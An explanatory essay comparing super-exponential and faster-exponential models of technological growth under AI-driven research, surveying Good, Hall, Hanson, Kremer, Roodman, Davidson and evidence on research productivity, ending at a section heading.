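# Super-exponential growth or a faster exponential: the shape of technological progress under advanced AI

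## What do the two models of growth say, and how do they differ?

Super-exponential growth and a faster exponential are two models of how technology could advance once artificial intelligence (AI) does much of the research. In both models, the growth rate rises. In the super-exponential model, it keeps rising because better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. In the faster-exponential model, it rises to a new level, perhaps a far higher one, and then stays there.

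The feedback loop behind both models already exists on a small scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Leading AI companies increasingly talk about having one system design and build its successor.

If AI only made research run ten times as fast, growth would still be exponential, but each year would bring what human researchers would have achieved in a decade. Ord thinks that this alone would introduce many of the dangers people associate with runaway AI. Under a faster exponential, a year of unusually fast progress would be followed by another like it, whereas under super-exponential growth the next year would be faster still.

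### Growth rates and the logarithmic plot

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. For fast growth, the continuous rate is easiest to use. If A is the level of a technology, its continuous growth rate is the speed at which A rises, divided by A. A technology that triples every year has a continuous rate of about 1.1 per year, the natural logarithm of 3. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by that rate, or about seven and a half months.

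Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate. Its formula is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, k the growth rate and t the time, and its doubling time is constant. The absolute amount added each year rises, so people often describe exponential growth as "accelerating" even though its growth rate doesn't change. This usage causes confusion, and ordinary graphs add to it because every exponential growth curve eventually looks very steep on them.

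The two models look different on a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this plot, and the line's slope is the growth rate. A faster exponential is a straight line followed by a steeper one. Super-exponential growth keeps curving upward because its growth rate rises without limit, so it eventually overtakes every straight line.

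Some super-exponential curves show singular growth, in which the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth is the standard example. But a rising growth rate does not by itself imply singular growth. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. On a logarithmic plot that is a parabola, which keeps getting steeper but has a finite height on every date.

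Much of the recent modeling obscures the difference between super-exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in finite time, because it usually assumes that the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to A raised to some power p. If p is negative, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. If p is zero, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite at time 1/(pk), where A starts at 1 and k is the initial growth rate. All super-exponential growth in this family of equations therefore becomes infinite in finite time, but other equations give super-exponential growth that remains finite at all times.

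### From Good's explosion to Hall's question

The idea of a runaway loop goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An editor's comment printed with the essay cautioned that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good machine would need a long time to make progress on them.

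Good (1965) gave the better-known version three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good considered an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

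This argument concerns the direction of a loop and contains no estimate of how much each round adds or how long it takes, the two quantities that determine the shape of the curve. The 1962 essay is no more specific. According to a note there, Good used "explosive" to mean only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which could also describe a sufficiently fast exponential.

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, asked directly what shape technological progress would take. Hall became president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group in Palo Alto, in February 2009 (*Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President*, 2009), and wrote a series of posts for its site on "the Singularity", a popular name for the upheaval expected after smarter-than-human intelligence arrives. Hall's *Singularity, part 2* dates from about mid-February,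 since the institute's list of posts places it directly after the news of the appointment. Hall's *Singularity or Bust* dates from August or early September, since it charts Chinese share prices up to August and Hall's follow-up post discusses a paper that MIT Technology Review (2009) covered on September 9.

In the February post, Hall objected to the word "singularity" on mathematical grounds. A singularity requires something to become infinite in finite time, which Hall thought would be hard to achieve under our physics. Hall argued that positive feedback loops produce exponentials, and that even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, the explosion would follow a very steep exponential. Hall therefore forecast a faster exponential for the world economy. Over about a decade, sometime in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s, annual growth would rise from roughly 5 percent to between 70 and 100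 percent. Hall estimated the size of the jump by extending the economist Robin Hanson's series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant growth, such as farming and industry.

Feedback can make growth faster than exponential. A simple nuclear chain reaction grows exponentially because each neutron produces, on average, the same number of new neutrons in the same time, however many there already are. Research may work differently. If a better AI system also shortens the generation time (the time one trip around the feedback loop takes), or gets a larger proportional gain from each trip, the growth rate rises as AI improves. Anders Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that in the standard equation for the growth of knowledge, any increasing returns, however small, produce a singularity in finite time. Whether real research has such returns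 is an empirical question that the chain reaction example doesn't help answer.

By late summer Hall was treating the question as more open. *Singularity or Bust* asks whether the Singularity will be just more exponential growth or something steeper. Hall observes there that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and that moving to a steeper line without a sharp corner requires a curve that bends upward. Hall called this join a "fillet curve", after the rounded strip that fills an angle between two surfaces. The growth rate rises along the curve, so the shift to a faster exponential includes a short stretch that looks super-exponential.

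Ord arrives at the same picture seventeen years later, with a human-speed exponential, then a period of rising growth rates as AI takes over the research, then a machine-speed exponential. The transition is super-exponential only locally, since it never overtakes an exponential faster than the second one. Ord notes that the yearly increases in the growth rate get smaller toward the end of the transition. In hyperbolic growth they get larger, so an observer could look for this difference. Early in the transition, however, the growth rate may rise in much the same way in both.

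Hall also argued that growth can outrun an exponential when something outside the loop feeds it, as when investors buy into a rising market because it is rising. He expected this to happen in AI within about a decade, once the technology worked well enough to interest mainstream investors. Work on financial bubbles by the physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues gives this idea some support. They fitted share prices with a faster-than-exponential curve whose oscillations quicken as it rises. On the S&P 500 index from 1950 to 2008, their method identified the bubbles that ended in October 1987, October 1997, August 1998 and early 2000. MIT Technology Review noted that a bubble need not end in a crash, since the growth may change to some other pattern. In AI, money from the rest of the economy can likewise steepen a growth curve for some years, but not indefinitely.

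### A worked comparison

The two models are easy to mistake for each other. Suppose, for example, that the level of technology, A, starts at 1 and is tripling every year, a continuous growth rate of about 1.1 per year.

In model S, the super-exponential one, the growth rate rises in proportion to A to the power 0.2. This feedback is weak, since each doubling of A raises the growth rate by only about 15 percent. The solution is A = (1 − 0.22t)^(−5), with t in years, which reaches infinity at about 4.5 years. The first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only about 4.5 years in total.

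In model F, the faster exponential, the growth rate doubles at once to 2.2 and stays there, so A = e^(2.2t), or about ninefold growth every year. The table also includes a version of F with Hall's rounded join, in which the growth rate climbs steadily from 1.1 to 2.2 over the first 2.27 years (the time model S takes to reach 2.2) and then stops rising.

| Year | No change (tripling yearly) | Model S | Model F | Model F with a gradual join |
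|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 81 | 24 |
| 3 | 27 | 220 | 735 | 210 |
| 4 | 81 | 40,000 | 6,600 | 1,900 |

At year 2, F has grown about 81-fold and S about 18-fold, so anyone judging by the level reached would call F the explosive case. The growth rate of S doesn't match that of F until year 2.27, when S stands at 32 and F at about 148. After that, S grows faster than F and overtakes it near year 3.6, at a level of about 2,900. By year 4, S is six times as high as F and is doubling every four weeks, while F still takes almost four months to double.

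An observer living inside model S would have trouble too. In the first year the technology grows 3.5-fold where the old trend predicted threefold, a difference that could easily be measurement error. In the second year it grows a little over fivefold. The observer might reasonably conclude that the trend had shifted to a faster exponential and extrapolate from the growth rate at year 2, which would give a forecast of about 920 for year 4 when the true figure is 40,000.

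The gradual version of F is the hardest to distinguish from model S. For three years the two are never more than about a third apart, and at year 3 they stand at 210 and 220. A year later one is twenty times the other. Measurements of AI are noisy, so even careful study of the early data would not have helped much to show which model was right.

Actual AI data show the same ambiguity. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. A pair of straight trends, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best overall, but on any single measure several other accelerating curves also did well. The data can also fit a curve that levels off. The evaluation group METR has reported exponential growth in AI's time horizon, the length in human working time of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success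 rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data, with its turning point already in the past. The paper aimed to show how fragile such extrapolations are and did not offer the curve as a rigorous forecast.

Ord gives a deeper reason why a few years of data cannot settle the matter. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the curve. Faster growth later can make up for slow stretches, and a curve that looks explosive now may straighten. A measurement over a finite period can be evidence for one model, but using it to forecast requires an assumption about the mechanism, and the forecast then depends mostly on that assumption.

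### What the infinity is for

Model S reaches ten billion at year 4.5 and infinity about two and a half weeks later. Neither side of the dispute has to believe that progress will literally become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to do so. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and says that few if any people find one of them, infinite progress, plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that writers now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including growth with no mathematical singularity.

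*singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports tests on six sets of technology data, five of them reaching back to the nineteenth century. All six were inconsistent with a plain exponential and consistent with shrinking doubling times, and a hyperbola was one of the simplest curves that fitted. According to the abstract, reaching a singularity is physically impossible, so hyperbolic growth must break down first.

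The super-exponential model shouldn't be dismissed because it contains an infinity. Exponential growth can't continue forever either, but it still describes the early spread of an epidemic well. Even if hyperbolic growth lasted only a few years, capability could increase enormously in that time. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to ignore the whole subject as unphysical, even though a model with an infinity may fit the present and near future well.

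How much the choice of model matters depends partly on the level at which growth stops. If A could never exceed 1,000, and growth did not slow near that limit, model F, the exponential, would reach it after about 3.1 years and model S, the super-exponential, after about 3.4. If the limit were 10,000, S would reach it four months before F. S pulls far ahead in level only when the limit is high, and even then the difference in dates may be modest. The models differ more in warning time, since S goes from 1,000 to 10,000 in five months, while F takes a little over a year.

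### Which quantity is growing?

So far A has stood loosely for "a technology", but in the debate it may mean the efficiency of AI software, the capability of AI systems, the progress of science or the output of the world economy. These can follow different curves at the same time, so some apparent disagreements about the shape of growth are about which quantity to plot.

Software efficiency is the easiest to model, and many recent papers choose it for that reason. If an improvement lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, the research workforce has doubled. Ord remarks that a runaway process of this kind would be an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion, and need not involve any increase in intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research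 output per unit of computing power on the tasks already automated. Gains in efficiency alone eventually run into a bottleneck, because the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest.

Capability is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and Ord points out that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are valid, and the relationship between inputs and capability is also uncertain. According to *From AGI to ASI*, continued exponential growth in effective computing power could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between.

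If we measure progress by the logarithm of A instead of A itself, model F's growth becomes linear instead of exponential, but model S still goes to infinity at 4.5 years. The choice of scale often determines whether growth counts as super-exponential, but it has much less effect on whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. There are exceptions when a scale has a maximum. When a system's success rate on a fixed set of tasks reaches 100 percent, the average time it runs before making a mistake could go to infinity, but the perfect score would still be a finite achievement. Ord has the same worry about time horizons. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks tested, but the system might still lack abilities that the tests leave out.

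Scientific progress is similarly hard to measure. According to Hall, the number of scientific papers grew exponentially from the 1700s on, doubling about every 15 years. But the number of papers is a poor guide to how much people have learned from them, so knowledge may have followed a quite different curve.

Hall preferred world output as the measure. According to the February essay, smart people and smart machines matter because they get things done faster and more cheaply, and if they do so on a scale worth calling a Singularity, the world economy will grow faster. This measure avoids having to define intelligence, but it is a demanding test and probably a late one, because AI software could improve super-exponentially for several years before the economy had built enough around it to affect total output.

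## Which model fits the long history of economic growth?

The world economy grows far faster today than it did in the Middle Ages or the Stone Age, and economists have described this rise in the growth rate in two ways. Robin Hanson divides history into a few long growth modes, each a faster exponential than the last. Michael Kremer and David Roodman fit the record with a single hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the population or the economy. The choice bears on AI because a series of modes suggests that growth may step up again, while a hyperbola suggests that an old acceleration might resume.

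### Hanson's growth modes

The economic historian DeLong (1998) estimated world output back to one million BC. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates, which begin with about ten thousand people around two million BC. This gave him 54 data points to fit.

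Hanson first tried adding several exponentials together. In such a sum, a fast-growing term can start out too small to notice, grow at its own rate for a very long time and then come to dominate the total. Four terms fitted with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era and seemed to be there only to make the industrial transition more gradual. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

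C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a near zero spreads it over a very long time. Three exponentials were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent. The estimate of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and only 0.094 for industry, which improved farming as well as displacing it.

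| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, flexible fit | Speed-up over the previous mode, flexible fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Unnamed bridging term | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

Hanson calculates the speed-up for hunting by treating the growth of animal brains as the previous mode. The largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. He admits that brain growth isn't obviously a kind of economic growth.

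If the next speed-up resembles one of these three, the flexible formula gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The plain sum gives about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), in which Hanson first announced the idea, forecast one month to four years. So the precision of "about two weeks" comes largely from the choice of formula, and it isn't clear that the flexible formula forecasts better. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. When Hanson refitted both formulas using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth for that century and the flexible formula, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold.

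Hanson's popular account, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a range that doesn't follow from its own figures. It puts the present doubling time at about 15 years and the two earlier speed-ups at 60-fold and 250-fold, and concludes that after a similar transition the economy would double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. The published range may have come from the flexible fit's doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives a roughly matching range of about nine days to five and a half weeks. Even at the slow end of the corrected range, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year.

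Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why faster growth took so long to arrive. Better technology in a single sector probably wouldn't set off the next mode, because it would hardly affect the whole economy. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, doubted that any one technology could quickly produce very fast growth, because it would have to raise the return on even the worst investment anyone makes. In the later popular article, he suggests that machines able to replace most human mental work could start a new mode. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would affect nearly everything.

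### One hyperbolic curve

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and the rate had halved by the time Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* appeared in 2020.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them. Technology grows at the rate g × p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person.

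Kremer then adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Better technology raises output, and population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the population rises by 1 percent and land stays fixed. Because p appears on the right-hand side, a larger population grows at a faster rate, which produces hyperbolic growth.

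The population estimates fit this pattern well. Around one million BC, perhaps 125,000 people were alive and the population grew by about 0.0003 percent a year. At the time of Christ, there were about 170 million people and the growth rate was 0.06 percent. In the 1960s, there were three billion people and the growth rate was 2 percent. Across 37 periods, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin.

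Kremer also compared regions that had long been out of contact with one another. The mechanism predicts that regions with more people advanced faster. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that the ranking of five such regions by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. This is good evidence that population affects technological progress, though with only five cases, other causes could have produced the same order. Eurasia, for example, seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia.

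Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more general curve to world output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

This is the equation given earlier for technology, with B in place of p, so any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic. Kremer's population data gave a B of about 1.2. Roodman's estimate for output is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time.

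Roodman's main innovation was the way he modeled chance. A plague or an early invention changes everything after it, but most earlier curve fits treated such events as isolated errors around a fixed line. Roodman borrowed the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, in which each shock feeds into later growth. In one set of simulated histories, the economy exploded before 3000 BC in one run and had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Actual world output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

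Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and might collapse instead of exploding. In one version of the model that included natural resources, the boom used them up and output crashed.

Roodman also checked the curve by fitting it only to the data before a given date and seeing how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The last four figures, all since 1990, were low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. The nineteenth century therefore looks like more of a break than a smooth hyperbola allows, which is a point in favor of growth modes.

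### Why the acceleration stopped

The hyperbola fits the recent record worst. The world economy grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, a little over five doublings. With B at 0.55, five doublings should have raised the growth rate about sevenfold. Yet world growth first passed 3 percent a year shortly after 1900, in the series that Davidson cites, and averaged less than 4 percent between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's flexible fit also overshoots, though by less. It implies that the economy should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years by 2020, but the latest doubling had taken about nineteen.

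In Kremer's model, population can't grow arbitrarily fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births no longer keep pace with it and income per person starts to rise. Kremer assumes, in line with studies of fertility, that population growth rises with income among the poor but falls with income among the rich. Rising income therefore eventually slows population growth. This is the demographic transition, the shift to small families that accompanied prosperity.

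Davidson uses this to explain both the long acceleration and its end. For thousands of years, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as output rose. More output then made people richer rather than more numerous, which broke the loop. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year. Davidson's preferred explanation is that growth in the number of researchers has roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

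AI could restore the missing link. If AI systems could do the work of people in both production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. The old loop gave super-exponential growth, so Davidson thinks we should expect the same from the new one by default. Even so, Davidson considers "explosive growth", meaning world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, plausible by 2100 but far from certain, and thinks stagnation is plausible too.

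More than a century of steady growth is a serious objection to simply extending the hyperbola. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's argument, which predicts steady growth as long as output doesn't create more workers. Steady growth is also surprisingly hard to explain. In most theories that try to explain technological progress, growth stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and a small change sends growth toward zero or infinity. Davidson therefore suspects that the last century was a temporary phase. The explanation Davidson finds most convincing ties steady growth to a growing population, and implies that without advanced AI, growth will slow as population growth slows.

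US growth doesn't easily fit that account. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about the same pace. A rising share of people working in research could explain this, but that share can't rise forever.

Davidson's case also doesn't depend entirely on ancient history. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find that standard models of modern growth can predict explosive growth once AI can broadly replace human labor, depending on how research is modeled and what remains scarce. They think the argument should persuade even someone who rejects the population story about the past. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

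### What the ancient data can support

All of these curves rely on estimates for periods when nobody collected the data. Roodman quotes a widely used atlas of historical population: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined where the numbers came from. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also fitted Roodman's kind of equation to population estimates up to 1700 and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. Zero, which means exponential growth, is well within that range. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and a single transition fits at least as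 well.

Kremer had anticipated part of the problem. If a population estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so random errors tend to make small populations appear to grow quickly, which works against the hyperbolic pattern. The regression also gave almost the same slope when Kremer used only the data since 200 BC. But this defense covers random errors, and helps little if the oldest figures are mostly guesses.

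In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that the critique is aimed mainly at Kremer's version, in which the growth rate rises in direct proportion to the size of the economy. An exponent of 0.55 would also produce a singularity, only more gradually. This is a fair correction, although 0.55 is also just above the upper end of Garfinkel's range.

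In the same discussion, Garfinkel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated what to believe if the old data are worthless. Christiano argued that growth accelerated more or less continuously after 1500, the only period with tolerable data, and that three separate exponentials fit this period badly even though they have more adjustable parameters. (The number of parameters also weakens Hanson's comparison of errors, since the four-term sum has eight free parameters and a hyperbola has three.) Garfinkel replied that a single transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. The spread of American crops like potatoes and corn also gave population an unusual boost just as the period began.

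They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel thought foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew in such different ways that each could plausibly have had its own maximum growth rate. Nomadic foragers, for instance, could accumulate little capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscle. Christiano accepted this for the start of farming. For industry, he objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely unless something explains why they all arose together. Garfinkel ended up finding the two stories about equally plausible.

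Another candidate is additive growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, has risen by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates, the percentage growth rate would have slowly fallen, so the path fits neither an exponential nor a hyperbola.

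It seems safe to say that the growth rate of the world economy has risen enormously and that much of the rise came after 1500. We can hardly know from the present data whether it had been rising steadily for ten thousand years before that. Even if it had not, that would be a weak reason to rule out another rise. As Davidson notes, anyone who believes the growth rate rose in sudden steps would have to explain why there will be no more of them.

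### Where the two readings meet

Growth modes and a hyperbola can also turn out to be nearly the same thing. Suppose that every mode lasts for about eight doublings, which is close to the nine for hunting and seven for farming in Hanson's popular article, and that each new mode is 60 times as fast as the last. The economy now doubles every 15 years, so it would double every three months in the next mode, and eight doublings would take two years. The mode after that would last 12 days, and the one after that about five hours. All the modes after the present one, infinitely many of them, would fit into

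8 × 15 / (60 − 1) ≈ 2 years.

Growth is exponential within each mode, but the series as a whole reaches infinity at a finite date. Over a long enough period, it resembles a hyperbola with steps. Output rises 256-fold during a mode, and the growth rate rises 60-fold from one mode to the next, which corresponds to a B of about 0.74. That is near the top of the 0.5 to 0.75 range implied by AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which fitted the long record separately.

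Roodman makes the same point about Hanson's extrapolation, noting that the revolution after next could arrive within days. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series of revolutions and asks only whether a world that has already changed growth modes several times might do so once more. He thinks physical limits would probably stop growth within a few decades anyway. So the historical pattern supports a faster exponential only if few steps remain or if the steps get smaller.

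In a February 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, Hall objects that roughly constant speed-ups lead to a mathematical singularity, and proposes that each should be about a quarter of the one before. Farming brought a 250-fold speed-up and industry a 60-fold one, so the next would be 15-fold and would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one. Hall adds that the speed-ups should probably level off at 1, meaning no further change, since a factor below 1 would be a slowdown. If the amount by which each one exceeds 1 shrank fourfold every time, for example, all the speed-ups after the 15-fold one would together multiply the growth rate only about elevenfold. The doubling time would settle at roughly a month, and growth would stay exponential from then on.

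Hall offers an independent reason for the one-year figure, but calls the comparison behind it a shot in the dark. The 15-year doubling time of scientific papers foreshadowed that of the mature industrial economy. Computing has more recently doubled about every year, and if it foreshadows the next growth mode in the same way, the economy will also double about every year.

The shrinking series rests on two speed-ups, and the drop from 250 to 60 depends on which doubling time represents industry. Using the 6.3 years from Hanson's flexible fit instead of the observed 15 gives speed-ups of about 250 and 140. The earlier speed-up, from brain growth to hunting, was about 150, so the three show no steady decline. If the last two are still the start of a shrinking series, the next speed-up would be about 84-fold, and the new doubling time would be four weeks instead of a year.

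## Is scientific discovery slowing down?

Davidson's preferred explanation for a century of steady growth is that new ideas became harder to find while more people looked for them. If so, AI systems that do research could speed up growth, because their numbers could grow much faster than a human population. But people who say that science is slowing down may mean that scientists make fewer discoveries each year, that each discovery takes more effort, or that the typical discovery is less original. These claims need separate evidence. If twice as many researchers make the same number of discoveries each year, output hasn't slowed, but each discovery takes twice the effort.

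Progress can accelerate even as the effort required for discoveries rises. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post, points out that research also gets more efficient and better staffed over time, and that growth depends on whether these gains outweigh the rising difficulty. Growth has sped up over most of history, so they generally must have.

### The output of science

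Judging by the number of papers, science isn't slowing. Researchers in science, engineering, mathematics and medicine publish about 3.5 million journal articles a year, according to *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026). Estimates of the growth rate depend on the database and the period. Bornmann and colleagues pooled four databases and found growth of about 4 percent a year over the modern era and 5 percent since 1945. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) found 5.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2021. At that rate, yearly output doubles in 13 years, close to Hall's estimate of 15 years for the period since the 1700s. In the 1960s, Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in measuring science, predicted that this growth would hit a ceiling in the twenty-first century as money and talent ran short, but it hasn't yet.

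University researchers also publish more on average. Tijssen and colleagues put the average at 2.0 papers per researcher in 2000 and 3.3 in 2021, though the rise leveled off after 2015. However, the number of papers per unit of university research spending has fluctuated around the same level since about 2003.

Some of the growth in the number of papers may be artificial. Universities count papers when they hire and promote people, which gives researchers a reason to split one result among several articles. Sobkowicz adds that databases now cover more journals and that paper mills (businesses that sell fake articles) inflate the total, though probably not by much.

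Economic productivity is a better test of whether discoveries have practical effects, and it looks less encouraging. Productivity growth in advanced economies began to slow about fifty years ago, according to the magazine Asterisk. Productivity is still rising, but along a slower exponential.

### How much effort each gain takes

The best-known evidence on effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (working paper 2017, published in the American Economic Review in 2020). They measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men. This shows how many people the money could hire, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, who tend to earn less. Most recent models of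 economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, meaning that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially.

Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. Eighteen times the effort produced the same growth rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. The factor depends on whose research is included. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8. Counting only Intel's research gives a factor of 347, but Intel was tiny in 1971.

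Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of US crop yields per acre with spending on research to raise them. For medicine, they compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. For each published cancer trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
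|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
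| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Research productivity in the US economy as a whole has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year. The economy-wide figure matters because research could become less productive within each technology but stay as productive overall, if inventors kept opening new ones (steam power, then electricity, then semiconductors). Most of the fall reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, since the economy's productivity growth fell by a little less than half. At this rate, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

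Research productivity hasn't declined everywhere. For cotton, it rose slightly if research on protecting the crop from pests and weeds is included. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a young field may get easier to find for a while. For new drugs, it had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the total fall by 2014 was fivefold. It fell at more than 85 percent of the publicly traded US companies sampled.

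These figures mix two things: how steeply research gets harder as a technology advances, and how far the technology has advanced. To separate them, Bloom and colleagues use the equation

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. When A improves by 1 percent, research productivity falls by about β percent. For chips, β is only 0.2, because research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the chips improved by 35 percent. For the US economy it is 3.4. So chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case for which they could calculate β, and their research productivity fell quickly because the industry advanced so quickly. This difference matters a great deal for how far automated research could accelerate.

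The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it makes sense that the next doubling takes more people than the first. Each researcher now achieves over a hundred thousand times as much as in 1971 if we count transistors added instead of percentage growth. That is a fair point about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But proportional gains are the right measure for the shape of the growth curve, because growth is linear if each researcher adds a constant amount and the number of researchers stays the same.

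### Why research productivity fell
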